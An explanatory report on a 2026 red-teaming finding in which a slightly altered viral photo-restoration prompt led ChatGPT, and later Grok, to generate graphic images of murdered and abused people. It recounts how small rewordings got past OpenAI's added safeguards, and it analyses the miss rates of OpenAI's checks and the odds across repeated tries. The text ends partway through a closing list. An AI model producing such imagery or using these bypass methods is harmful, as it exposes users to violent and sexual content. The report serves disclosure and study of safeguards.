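# OpenAI's June 2026 safeguards against graphic crime-scene images in ChatGPT

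## What happened between May and July 2026

In May 2026 Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for security faults, found that a small change to a popular joke made ChatGPT produce realistic pictures of murdered, injured and abused people. Mindgard told OpenAI and got an automated reply. In June the BBC put the findings to OpenAI, which then added safeguards. Mindgard's researchers reported that further small changes still got around them, and in mid-July Mindgard was still waiting for a satisfactory fix.

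ChatGPT is a chatbot that responds to a user's typed instructions, called a prompt, with text or pictures. It makes pictures using two models, which are programs that have learned their tasks from many examples. The chat model reads the request, and the image model generates the picture. Users can also upload a photo and ask for changes. OpenAI lists adding, removing, combining and blending among the possible edits. Repairing old family photos has become a common use, and eWeek's *6 AI Photo Restoration Trends* describes people who scan decades-old albums and use ChatGPT or Gemini, Google's chatbot, to recover a grandfather's faded face in seconds.

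The word "restore" is misleading here, because ChatGPT takes the uploaded photo as a prompt and makes a new image that resembles it, as PetaPixel explained in *Cops Use ChatGPT to Edit Drugs Bust Photo, Goes Horribly Wrong* (2025). A police department learned this in 2025, when an officer used ChatGPT to add the department's patch to a photo of a drugs seizure. ChatGPT added the patch but also altered the packaging around the drugs, and nobody noticed until the department had posted the picture online. The image model can also make a picture with no photo to start from.

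OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT forbid sexual violence, intimate pictures of people who have not consented, sexual material involving children, and attempts to bypass its safeguards. Its guidance also excludes erotica and extreme violence, with exceptions for some educational, historical, artistic and news uses, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026). In early spring 2026, OpenAI postponed an "adult mode" that would have allowed erotic conversation, so the stricter rules were in force when Mindgard ran its test.

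A jailbreak is an input that gets a system to produce what its safeguards should prevent. Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it break its own rules. Much of it consists of looking for jailbreaks so that the maker can fix the faults before someone with worse motives uses them. Peter Garraghan, a professor of computer science at Lancaster University, founded Mindgard, which sells red-teaming to companies that use AI. Mindgard's published findings also serve as advertising, which is a reason to look for independent confirmation but not to disbelieve them.

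Mindgard had a similar exchange with OpenAI a few months earlier, about a fault that let users make sexualised pictures of invented and real people. According to Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), the company found the fault on 1 January 2026, reported it to OpenAI on 28 January and published its findings on 19 February. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem. Mindgard then adjusted the same prompt and still got troubling pictures, according to the security company Malwarebytes in *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026). Some later coverage confuses the two cases. CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts*, for example, mentions disclosures in January 2026 in its summary of the later finding, although Mindgard reported that finding in May.

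### The missing-photo prompt

The joke that Mindgard altered was to ask ChatGPT to restore an attached photo without attaching one. The sensible answer is that the photo is missing, but in many cases ChatGPT drew a strange picture instead. On 8 June, Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* tentatively credited the discovery to Kris Kashtanova, who had posted about it on X. People who tried the prompt filled the replies with odd and often frightening pictures.

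The effect was not reliable. When Android Authority's writer tried the prompt, ChatGPT kept replying that it had received no image, even when the writer insisted otherwise. The writer got pictures only after uploading a blank white image, and describes the results as weird, sometimes disgusting and never quite normal. Asked what had happened, ChatGPT called its picture "a hallucinated scene rather than a restoration of the uploaded image". Hallucination is the usual term for material that a model makes up and presents as genuine. The explanation is plausible, but it is poor evidence of what happened inside the system, because a chatbot generates explanations of its own behavior in the same way as any other answer.

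Gemini did the opposite, returning the blank picture when given it and drawing random scenes when given no picture. Most of the scenes were peculiar and fairly harmless, but the third struck the writer as close to illegal, and Android Authority decided not to print it. This is one journalist's account of a handful of tries, with the worst picture withheld. Still, it suggests that the odd behavior was not confined to OpenAI's product and that the joke could lead to a disturbing picture before anyone at Mindgard was involved. Both points are relevant to the later dispute.

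Press coverage of the joke falls between 6 and 8 June, but Mindgard says it examined "a viral prompt" in early May, a month before most people had heard of one. Blockchain.News' *AI Safety Bypass Exploit Exposed* (2026), a short summary of posts on X, makes the earlier date credible. The page is dated 7 May and describes a similar photo-restoring prompt as already viral. It is too thin to rely on for technical details, but it does show that a prompt of this kind was circulating at about the time Mindgard gives for its test. The June articles covered a second, larger wave of interest. Kashtanova probably made the joke famous without being the first to try it.

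### Mindgard's test and its report to OpenAI

In its 14 July post, *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, Mindgard wrote that "altering just a word or two" of the viral prompt turned merely creepy pictures into objectionable ones. The company said it had not asked for violent or sexual subjects, and that ChatGPT had supplied them in response to an open-ended request. Critics reject that description of the altered prompt, and much of the later argument is about who is right.

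Jim Nightingale, a researcher at Mindgard, wrote up the finding. He said the pictures had left him in tears and that he had seen "the very dark side of what is underneath", according to Malwarebytes. Some readers found this tone unprofessional for a security report, and a few suspected a publicity exercise. Others tried to repeat the result and got only a message that there was no image. A few failed attempts don't prove that the prompt never works, because ChatGPT can respond differently to the same prompt each time, as the Android Authority trial had already shown.

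Mindgard sent its findings to OpenAI in May and received only an automatic reply. The researchers believe OpenAI later tried to block the altered prompt, and they easily got around the block. This first block is the least certain event in the sequence, because the researchers inferred it from outside the company. If it did happen, OpenAI acted on the problem before any journalist contacted it, and did so without telling Mindgard.

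### The BBC's report and OpenAI's answer

The BBC made the fault public after speaking to Nightingale and Garraghan and putting their findings to OpenAI. Its report appeared on 17 or 18 June, and was certainly out by the morning of the 18th in London, when the Pakistani newspaper The News International summarised it in *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026). Most of what other outlets printed that week comes from the BBC's text, so agreement among their articles is not independent confirmation.

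The BBC described realistic pictures of people with severe injuries, some of them apparently dead, and other pictures that implied a sexual crime. One was titled "Grim crime scene aftermath". The people were fictional adults generated by the image model. Mindgard covered parts of the pictures before publishing any, but Malwarebytes still chose not to link to them.

According to InternetUA, Garraghan complained that an entirely innocent instruction had led to very bad pictures. He was most worried that the system had produced violent and sexual scenes without a direct request.

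OpenAI replied that it had looked into the trend and had introduced additional safeguards against requests of this type. It added that it already used several layers of protection, combining automated systems with human review, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images* also reported. "Additional safeguards" could mean a filter on the wording of requests, stricter inspection of finished pictures or a change to the model itself, and these would differ considerably in how much they stopped. It is also unclear which problem OpenAI meant by "trend". The word fits the joke that thousands of people were sharing in June at least as well as it fits the altered prompt that Mindgard had reported in May.

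OpenAI almost certainly added the safeguards in response to the BBC's questions, weeks after Mindgard's report and before the public knew of the fault. IBTimes UK reports that the change came after the BBC contacted OpenAI, which matches the BBC's own account, and summaries of the BBC's article were already quoting OpenAI's statement on 18 June. InternetUA instead reports that OpenAI announced the safeguards after the article came out.

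Reporters also differed on which version of ChatGPT Mindgard had tested. Most named GPT-5.4. The News International called it the latest version, and the Irish site TechCentral.ie, in *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026), called it "the current version". The Ukrainian site InternetUA called it the second most recent public version. InternetUA is probably right, because a hurried writer is more likely to leave out "second" than to add it unprompted.

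CybersecAsia conflated two models when it wrote of a "GPT-5.4 image generation system". GPT-5.4 is a chat model that reads the request, and a separate image model draws the picture. Naming only GPT-5.4 identifies the software that accepted the altered prompt, but not the image model, whose training data Nightingale blamed for what he saw. It also does not show whether someone using a newer chat model in June would have had the same image model behind it.

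### After the new safeguards

Mindgard's researchers immediately disputed the fix, claiming in the BBC's report that small changes to the prompt could get past the new safeguards. On 19 June, TechCentral.ie described them as stuck in a "cat-and-mouse game" with OpenAI. According to InternetUA, they said the problem had not gone away entirely, although OpenAI was still working on it.

Malwarebytes wrote on 1 July that Mindgard published Nightingale's account on 22 June and that OpenAI replied to the BBC afterwards. Both dates are too late, because newspapers had printed OpenAI's reply by 18 June, and by then people online were already arguing about Nightingale's account and quoting the passage about his tears. Mindgard may have revised the post and given it a new date, or Malwarebytes may have misread the page. In either case, the 22 June date is not evidence that Mindgard waited until after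 the BBC's report to publish.

The disagreement was still unresolved on 14 July, when Mindgard wrote that it was awaiting "a satisfactory fix". In a follow-up test, which Mindgard did not date, a slightly changed prompt had produced the same behaviour. Mindgard inferred that OpenAI had added a fairly simple filter without changing the image model's underlying tendency. This was a guess, since Mindgard could not inspect the system, and OpenAI had not described the fix in enough detail for outsiders to check it.

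The same post disclosed that the jailbreak also worked on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Mindgard had reported the fault to SpaceXAI on 12 June and had again received an automated reply. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported this on the day the post appeared. Grok had repeatedly refused the prompt when Axios reporters tried it before publication.

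ChatGPT had a newer image model by early September, when Axios tried it for *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026), so anyone who repeated Mindgard's test today would be testing a different model from the one that generated the images in May.

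## How ChatGPT makes and checks an image

Every picture that Mindgard obtained in May had passed at least one OpenAI check on the request and another on the finished picture. OpenAI describes these checks in its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a document that sets out the model's risks and the results of OpenAI's own tests. The card came out on 21 April, a few weeks before Mindgard found the fault. Images 2.0 probably generated Mindgard's pictures.

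### From request to picture

The chat model first interprets a request for a picture, then passes instructions to the image model. OpenAI's software can inspect the request at this hand-over. In its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), OpenAI described image generation as "embedded natively" in the chat model of the time. In the 2026 card, it describes sending a request to an image generation model but doesn't explain how much that model shares with the chat model.

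The chat model is itself a safeguard, because it can decline a request or answer it in words, for example by pointing out that a photo is missing. In ChatGPT's thinking mode, the chat model reasons about the request and can search the web before drawing starts. OpenAI trained this mode to turn a harmful request into a harmless one and draw that instead.

Next, classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) check whether the prompt breaks OpenAI's rules, and the system blocks any prompt they flag. A larger "safety reasoning model", which OpenAI trained to apply its content rules to text and pictures, then inspects everything the image model will receive, including any photo the user uploaded. If it finds a violation, the image model does not generate an image.

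These checks have little to detect in the missing-photo prompt, because it comes with no photo to inspect and its wording resembles that of many people who want a grandparent's portrait repaired. Critics doubt that Mindgard's altered prompt was equally innocuous, but it passed the prompt check, since ChatGPT then drew the pictures.

After the image model generates a picture, the safety reasoning model inspects it. This output check is the only one of these safeguards that examines the picture itself rather than the request. If the picture breaks the rules, the user never sees it. The output check matters most when an innocent request produces a prohibited picture, because the earlier checks have no grounds for blocking the request.

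An image that passes the checks appears on the user's screen. It carries a label in its file data and an invisible watermark, which help people establish later that it came from ChatGPT but don't prevent anyone from seeing it. OpenAI also looks for misuse afterward. *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that analyse what users write and do, and OpenAI can close the accounts of people who break its rules. Closing an account may stop someone from making more bad images, but only after the first has been made.

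OpenAI told the BBC that it combines automated systems with human review. The card describes only automated checks between the user's request and the display of the image, and it mentions human reviewers only in connection with biological misuse. For violent images, people probably review activity afterwards, once the software has flagged it. A developer can also act much earlier by leaving violent pictures out of the training data.

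### What the rules forbid

OpenAI's usage policies set out what people may do with its services, while a separate document, the Model Spec, describes how its models should behave. If a user asks for a joke picture and the model responds with a realistic murder victim, the model may well have violated the Model Spec even though the user has hardly broken the usage policies.

The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. It prohibits getting around safeguards and using the services for sexual violence or for "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence". The version in force in May dated from 29 October 2025, and a copy of the earlier *Usage policies* contains the same bans on violence and sexual violence. The current text also prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", which is a fair description of Mindgard's work. This ban probably applied in May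 too, because OpenAI's summary of the November changes does not mention it.

OpenAI's ban on using ChatGPT for violence does not clearly cover pictures of violence. Its guidance for people who make pictures, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), does not clearly cover them either. The guidance prohibits content that promotes or causes harm, such as intimate pictures made without consent and the glorification of terrorism. It mentions "realistic graphic violence" only in a list of things that OpenAI would remove from the public feed of Sora, a video app it shut down in March 2026.

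The Model Spec is much clearer. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on testing whether models follow their makers' written rules, reprints the relevant passage. The rule bars models from producing erotica, "extreme gore" or scenes of illegal or non-consensual sex, and it explicitly covers pictures as well as text and sound. It makes an exception for "scientific, historical, news, creative or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate".

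That exception is broad. A medical student may need a picture of a wound, and a novelist may want a cover with a body on it. OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, used a simpler standard. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content*, OpenAI instructed the model not to serve material unsuitable for a professional setting, a category that could include extreme gore. Unlike that standard, the later rule requires checking a picture's purpose as well as its contents.

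Other published image rules have the same problem. The policy printed in *CompAgent* (2025), a paper on automated image checking, permits educational content about violence and discussion of violent events in history. It also lists guidance on sexual health as forbidden under one heading and allowed under another. People can usually work out the purpose of such a policy, but a program applying it to millions of pictures will sometimes misjudge them, even if it follows the text closely.

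OpenAI does not claim that the Model Spec accurately describes what its models do. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, it writes that the Spec usually describes behavior up to three months ahead of the present, that no training process can cover every situation, and that some unusual cases appear only when very large numbers of people use a system. A request to restore a photo that nobody attached is an example. OpenAI relies on other safeguards, such as monitoring, to deal with what training misses.

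The adult mode mentioned earlier would probably have made no difference to Mindgard's pictures, because it was meant for sexual content, not gore. It also covered only text conversations and kept the limits on explicit pictures, according to Parameter's *OpenAI scraps adult chatbot feature and Sora video app in major pivot*, though that is a weak source for an important detail. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the mode in October 2025, and OpenAI delayed it twice before shelving it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

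OpenAI's wellbeing advisers had unanimously opposed Adult Mode. Its age-estimation software also mistook minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. Android Authority reported that OpenAI had told the Financial Times it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats before deciding. In September, the plan still had no launch date and the existing restrictions still applied, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

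### How OpenAI tested the checks

For the Images 2.0 card, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures in every category it tracks, including violence and sexual content. It ran 3,112 of these prompts in standard mode. An automated grader then assessed each picture ten times, and OpenAI counted a picture as breaking the rules if that was the consensus of the ten judgements.

In normal use, ChatGPT never generates an image from a request that fails the prompt check. But for the test, OpenAI wanted to know how both checks would perform on the same set of violating images, so it recorded what each would have caught on its own. This shows how much the second check adds to the first.

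The prompts produced few violating images in thinking mode, so OpenAI reran them until it had enough to measure recall, the share of violating images that a check catches. As a result, the thinking-mode total is more than twice as large.

| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0% of all images) | 464 (6.7% of all images) |
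| Output check caught | 598 (87.3% of violating images) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Prompt check caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Prompt check caught and output check missed | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| At least one check caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Both checks missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe results | 3,085 (99.1% of all images) | 6,886 (99.2% of all images) |

OpenAI emphasises the last row, where the two modes are almost equal. Thinking mode produces far fewer violating images because the chat model often replaces a harmful request with a harmless one, while standard mode relies on the checks to stop the larger number it produces. OpenAI is right that this difference does not make standard mode less safe overall.

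However, the 99% figures are a poor measure of how well the checks work, because 2,427 of the 3,085 safe results in standard mode were pictures that broke no rule. The checks' combined recall is a better measure. It is 96.1% in standard mode and 87.5% in thinking mode, so a violating image generated in thinking mode is about three times as likely to reach the user. Perhaps the requests that get past the chat model's rewriting are the ambiguous ones, which are also the hardest to check.

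That matters for the missing-photo prompt because the chat model can replace a harmful request only if something in the request marks it as harmful. A request that looks innocent may go through unchanged. Thinking mode then loses its main advantage and relies on checks that caught less in this test.

OpenAI also tested the safety reasoning model on pictures that could help someone make a dangerous biological substance. An expert had found that, in limited cases, Images 2.0 could draw diagrams accurate enough to help a novice. OpenAI wrote a separate rule for such pictures and tested the model on 772 of them. It reports that the model's recall and its precision (the share of blocked pictures that actually break the rules) were comparable to those of OpenAI's text safeguards, but it gives no figures. The card does not mention precision for violence or sexual content.

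The count of violating images also depends on the grader. Ten judgements reduce random mistakes, but they don't help if the grader consistently passes a certain kind of picture. If the output check has the same weakness, it will pass those pictures too, so they will never appear among the 685 and the recall figure will be too high. OpenAI reports that it had recently moved its evaluation away from matching pictures to forbidden categories and towards estimating real harm. The two approaches could easily give different verdicts on a realistic picture of an invented murder victim.

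### Two calculations

Several checks catch more violating images than one, but the gain is smaller when they miss the same images. In standard mode, the output check missed 87 of the 685 violating images, or 12.7%, and the prompt check missed 156, or 22.8%. If the two checks failed independently, both would miss about 20 images, or 2.9% (12.7% × 22.8%). OpenAI counted 27, or 3.9%, so the checks missed the same images more often than they would by chance.

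The tendency is modest. The difference is seven images, and chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in twenty even if the checks were independent. In thinking mode, the same calculation predicts that 12.0% would escape, and 12.5% did, a difference of about two images. The checks may share some weaknesses, but most of the misses would have happened even if they didn't. A likely cause of any overlap is that borderline requests lead to borderline pictures, which are hard for both checks.

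In Mindgard's case, the altered prompt had already passed the prompt check and only the output check remained, so a narrower figure is more useful. In standard mode, the output check missed 27 of the 156 violating images that the prompt check had missed, or about one in six. In thinking mode, it missed 58 of 242, or almost one in four. These rates come from adversarial prompts that OpenAI wrote, and the check might miss more or fewer images from innocent-looking requests. Still, the rates suggest that the output check alone was never a very strong barrier.

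Repeated tries raise the chance of a miss. In standard mode, there were 27 misses in 3,112 tries, a rate of 0.87%, or about one in 115. If each try is independent, the chance of at least one miss in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − 0.0087)^*n*. That is about 8% for 10 tries, 50% for 80 and 93% for 300. Eighty requests is a lot for a casual user but not for a professional tester. Thinking mode is nearly the same, reaching 50% at about 83 tries.

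The tries are probably not independent, because some prompts are much more likely to work than others. If 27 of OpenAI's prompts got past the checks every time and the other 3,085 never did, the average would still be 0.87%. In that case, someone who picked a prompt at random for each try would need about 80 tries for an even chance of getting past the checks, but anyone who already had one of the 27 would succeed on the first try.

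The truth presumably lies between that extreme and equal odds for every prompt. OpenAI's repeated runs in thinking mode could show how often the same prompt fails twice, but the card gives only totals. People share the prompts that work, so anyone who copies one from social media, or a researcher who changes one word in it, starts with much better odds than the average.

These rates come from adversarial test prompts, so multiplying them by the total number of pictures ChatGPT makes would not show how many violating images reach users. Only if every request resembled those prompts would a rate of 0.87% mean 870,000 violating images per 100 million pictures. Most people ask for things like logos and birthday cards, and OpenAI warns that its test prompts do not represent ordinary use. An estimate would require the share of everyday requests that lead to violating images, which the card does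 not give.

The missing-photo prompt does not fit neatly into either group. The people who shared it in June were not trying to produce forbidden pictures, but their request was not ordinary either. A test made up of deliberately harmful prompts could easily have left out requests like this one, and its results would then be of little use for estimating how often the joke went wrong.

### Why the checks may have let the pictures through

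OpenAI has not publicly explained why its checks passed the pictures that the BBC reported on in June. The possible reasons below are inferences from OpenAI's documents and published descriptions of the pictures.

The simplest explanation is that the output check missed some images, as it did with about one violating image in eight in OpenAI's own test. Mindgard's researchers, whose job is to try variations, would then have found some of the failures that readers of the card would expect. Nightingale, quoted by Malwarebytes, described a more dramatic failure, saying that ChatGPT's content filters "completely fell away". Whether that is accurate depends on how many attempts he made. One violating image in a hundred tries would be in line with the card, but one in every two or three would mean that the altered prompt had exploited a specific weakness.

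One of ChatGPT's titles for the pictures mentioned a crime scene and another mentioned fear and restraint, according to the BBC report republished in Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. The system had therefore produced a fairly clear account of what the pictures contained. If the chat model wrote the titles before the drawing began, the safety reasoning model may have received a plain description of the scene and let it through. If the titles came afterwards, one part of ChatGPT described the picture correctly while another part approved it for display.

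An exception for legitimate contexts could explain why that was not enough. Archives, newspapers and history books contain real photographs of crime scenes, and someone might have a good reason to restore one. A request framed as photo restoration could therefore make a grim picture look like a historical document. The exception for creative work is even broader, since a frame from a crime film may look much the same as one of Mindgard's pictures. The output check cannot determine what a user will do with a picture, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models can rely only on what they can observe in the conversation.

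One weakness of this explanation is that the exceptions depend on context, and a user who asks ChatGPT to restore a missing photo provides almost none. Nobody had mentioned a history project or a film. OpenAI would also have had little reason to add safeguards against these requests if it had considered the pictures a proper use of the exception.

OpenAI may also have made the checks lenient to avoid blocking too many lawful pictures. Any such check has a threshold, either a numerical score or a written instruction about how sure to be, and a stricter threshold catches more violating images but also blocks more lawful ones. If, for example, one request in a thousand leads to a violating image and the output check wrongly blocks 1% of lawful pictures, then out of 100,000 pictures it would block about 1,000 lawful ones and fewer than 100 violating ones. The people affected would include nurses,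 war historians and fans of horror films, and many of them would complain.

OpenAI writes in its usage policies that it revises its rules partly to make sure they are "not overly restrictive". But it does not report in the card how many lawful pictures the checks blocked in the test, so outsiders cannot tell how lenient the threshold was.

A lenient threshold explains some of Mindgard's pictures better than others. Capital FM describes one of a frightened, clothed person who had been tied up, and its description doesn't mention blood. The picture implied a crime without clearly showing gore or sexual activity, so a cautious check could have passed it as a scene from a thriller. Realistic pictures of people with severe injuries are much harder to explain by a lenient threshold, because even a lenient check should stop them. An ordinary miss or a specific weakness in the output check is more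 likely for those. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing each check's results for Mindgard's requests and pictures, if it kept those records.

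## Four readings of the incident

Without such records, people have had to interpret the pictures using what Mindgard, the BBC and OpenAI chose to make public. Mindgard blames something the model learned. OpenAI treats the incident as a new pattern of use that it had to update its safeguards to handle. Many of the engineers who argued about it online think the pictures were roughly what Mindgard had asked for. A specialist in testing AI, the British government and a charity are among those who doubt that an AI developer can deal with such faults alone.

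### Mindgard

Garraghan told the BBC that ChatGPT had produced gory and sexualised pictures of "its own volition", meaning that nobody had named the subject. Mindgard considers this the most serious part of the finding. When a user asks for gore and gets it, a filter has failed. Getting gore after leaving the subject open also shows that the model tends to produce it, and a better filter would hide that tendency without removing it.

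Nightingale traces the tendency to the training data. He wrote of dark corners in the model's "latent space", the internal map where an image model places similar pictures close together. The pictures it learned from shape the regions of that map, and a prompt steers the model to one of them. In a passage that Malwarebytes quotes, he said the dead woman in one picture was not real, "but she is based on someone", or perhaps on many murdered women. He also wrote that getting the result had been too easy and had taken no real hacking.

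Mindgard's best argument for blaming the model is a comparison with Grok. Mindgard reports that, given the same prompt, ChatGPT produced images that looked like police photographs or phone footage, while Grok's resembled horror film stills and magazine centrefolds. If the prompt alone determined the images, they should have been more alike. Garraghan told Axios that the difference could come from the models' training data. Mindgard therefore recommends the prompt as a stress test of how companies have trained their models, and says that it works on several other models, which it does not name.

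Mindgard found ChatGPT's pictures more disturbing than Grok's, but Malwarebytes calls Grok the worse offender, citing a test in which 45 of 55 prompts produced sexualised pictures. The two judgements are compatible because Mindgard compared how disturbing the pictures were, while Malwarebytes compared how often they appeared.

Mindgard concludes that OpenAI blocked a particular wording without changing the model's tendency to produce such images. It argues that a company that trains a model on offensive pictures can't expect filters to keep that material from resurfacing. Garraghan also thinks his team stopped well short of the worst possible results. He told Axios that someone could adapt the technique to make deepfakes, which are convincing fake pictures of real people, and that more testing would probably turn up material serious enough to interest the police. These are predictions, but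 Mindgard does have some evidence involving real people. It comes from the separate fault Mindgard reported in January, for which the researchers showed the BBC a new picture they had made by an alternative method.

### OpenAI

OpenAI did not dispute the pictures when it answered the BBC, and it has said little about the incident since. It gives a fuller defence in the documents it publishes with each image model, where it argues that no single check has to be perfect as long as each catches much of what the others miss. OpenAI can point to its April test, in which 99% of results were safe. Because it wrote the test prompts to provoke violations, it can argue that most people will never see a violating image.

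Monitoring is meant to deal with images that get past the safeguards. OpenAI writes that it retrains its safety classifier using the feedback it collects, and it followed the same pattern when it added safeguards in June. According to the BBC report that Capital FM republished, OpenAI was also still introducing protections that would encourage the model not to make a picture in response to the prompt. These would go further than banning certain words. They might train ChatGPT to detect that there is nothing to restore, which would solve the problem for people sharing the joke even if the image model could still draw gore.

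OpenAI described more safeguards in September, when it released a new generation of image models. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes classifiers that prevent or reduce the use of harmful material in training, a step not mentioned in the April card. It also describes a check that considers an uploaded picture together with the request, and OpenAI says it trained its safety reasoning model to consider the intent behind a prompt. These changes address two of the complaints against the company, that it trained the model on anything it could find and that its filters only matched words.

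The new card also breaks the test results down by subject, which the April card did not do. Among prompts meant to produce violence or gore, 1.93% got a violating image past the checks on Images 2.0. The rate was 0.64% for one of the two new models and 1.93% for the other. OpenAI acknowledges that none of the differences in how many violating images got through were statistically significant, that its automated labels may contain errors, and that the results apply only to a fixed set of test prompts.

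On this view, safety is continuous maintenance, and a fault found in May informs the next version. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which collects these documents, already lists a card for Images 2.6. OpenAI's rules also forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, so it can regard someone who keeps rewording a blocked prompt as an attacker rather than a customer the product has failed. In the statements the BBC printed, OpenAI did not respond to Nightingale's claim about the training data.

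### The sceptics

Most of the sceptics were engineers commenting on online forums in June. They mainly objected that the altered prompt was less innocent than Mindgard made it sound. It named no subject, but they thought it hinted at forbidden content and that the model responded to that hint. One remarked that a person who received such a message with the attachment missing would not imagine butterflies. Another compared a prompt to a coordinate in latent space and said this one pointed straight at the darker areas. That argument turns Nightingale's own explanation against him, because even if the dark corner exists, the user may have chosen to go there.

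Several readers denied that Mindgard had found a vulnerability. They said that anyone who wants gore can find it with a search engine, and that a chatbot that can produce it is no more defective than a library that holds gruesome novels. One reader compared the news to a report that people can use spray paint for graffiti. Some also said they had tried and failed to repeat the result.

They were also unconvinced by the claim about real victims. Image models can combine things they have learned separately, so they can show gymnasts made of pasta without having been trained on footage of any. A model might assemble a murder scene in the same way, from horror films, stage make-up and ordinary pictures of people lying down. If so, removing photographs of real crimes from the training data would not necessarily prevent such images.

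Some engineers went further and argued that nobody can fix this kind of fault completely. In an ordinary database, a programmer can keep commands separate from the data users type. A language model receives its maker's instructions and the user's text as one stream, so a user may always be able to find words that override the instructions. Others replied that nobody had proved this. A maker might, for example, label each piece of text with its origin in a way that users could not forge. If the fault cannot be fixed completely, finding another jailbreak adds little to what is already known.

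A worry about how companies would react lay behind the technical objections. Filters that block gore also tend to block harmless requests, and one commenter feared that alarm over scary pictures would leave the public with weakened AI while companies and governments kept the powerful versions. Someone with this worry can accept every fact in Mindgard's account and still think publishing it was harmful.

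Quite a few sceptics of Mindgard's theory about the model still thought that OpenAI had done a poor job. They were astonished that no simple program had recognised the finished pictures as gore, and some guessed that ChatGPT had no output check, though this conflicts with OpenAI's description of its system.

They also questioned the motives of Mindgard, which has a documented commercial interest. In August 2026 it raised $30 million in a Series A round, usually a young company's first large sale of shares to professional investors. Lancaster University's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company* reports that the round, led by Album VC, was among the largest of its kind for a British cyber security company, and that Mindgard will spend the money on product engineering, sales and marketing. Its customers include large companies in finance, pharmaceuticals, gaming and healthcare,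 according to IT Brief UK.

The ChatGPT finding is part of what Mindgard sells. FinTech Global's *Mindgard raises $30m to tackle AI security risks* lists it with faults in the programming tools Cursor and Google's Antigravity as research that feeds the company's commercial platform. Mindgard's *Offensive Security* says the company has made public more than 175 AI vulnerabilities, which continuously strengthen its product. The company's July post on ChatGPT and Grok gives the need for independent red-teaming as one of three main lessons and ends by offering readers a free risk-management checklist.

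Mindgard's commercial interest gives little reason to doubt that ChatGPT made the pictures, because BBC journalists saw some of them and how the researchers had prompted the system. It gives more reason to be cautious about which findings Mindgard chose to publicise and how it described them. A company with so many findings gains most from publicising the shocking ones, and it has little incentive to report how many attempts produced nothing. But Mindgard's customers pay for accurate tests, so a finding that proved false would cost it business. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in making the fault look small and the repair complete.

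### The case for outside checks

Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and an expert in evaluating AI models, took no part in Mindgard's research. She told the BBC that the companies face a "mountainous" task and described the contest over safeguards as "a game of cat and mouse", in which better protections lead to more sophisticated ways around them. She sees the underlying difficulty as models' failure to understand intent, context or propriety. A human illustrator would notice that the photo was missing and know that a murder scene was a terrible response to a joke. A model's makers have to foresee each such mistake and train or filter against it.

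The British government was more hopeful. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told the BBC that safeguards were improving but needed more work. The government's AI Security Institute had found jailbreaks for a range of harmful requests in every system it tested in 2025. The department proposed that the institute keep working with developers to strengthen security before they release their models.

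CARE, a British Christian charity, was more concerned with the people in the pictures. In *ChatGPT used to create violent and sexualised images*, the charity adds ChatGPT to a list of tools, including Grok, that critics have faulted for making explicit pictures. It notes that people can trick such tools into using real faces, and it repeats Nightingale's concern about the training data. It also quotes Chowdhury on the size of the task, under a heading that uses her word "mountainous".

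Malwarebytes makes the most direct argument against leaving safety to AI companies, which is that competition can weaken their safeguards. It cites a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit research group, which found that some AI companies' safety frameworks allow them to soften their safeguards if competitors do. If one company did so, others could follow, even if each would have preferred to stay strict. Malwarebytes advises users to treat safety guarantees on commercial image tools as "marketing copy with footnotes". Like Mindgard, it sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in promoting this distrust.

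These people agree more on the difficulty than on the remedy. Only the government named a body to do the checking, and it described that body as working with the companies, not policing them. Neither Chowdhury, in the remarks the BBC printed, nor CARE called for a particular kind of inspection. Chowdhury's argument somewhat weakens the case for relying on inspectors, because outside testers also have to guess which odd request will go wrong next. Someone who shares CARE's concerns might worry less about testing than about which pictures companies may use for training. Mindgard also wants independent testing, but as a service that companies buy.

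### Where the readings part

A person need not accept any of these readings whole. It would be consistent to think that Mindgard's prompt invited violence, as the sceptics say, and also that OpenAI's repair was superficial, as Mindgard says. The dispute comes down to five points:

- **What the prompt asked for.** If the altered prompt invited violence, Mindgard found an ordinary jailbreak. If it didn't, the model's own tendencies need explaining.
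- **Where the pictures came from.** Photographs of real victims in the training data would support Nightingale's account and give OpenAI something to remove. Scenes assembled from harmless material would be much harder to prevent that way.
- **Whether the fix held.** OpenAI may have changed how ChatGPT treats such requests, or it may only have blocked one wording.
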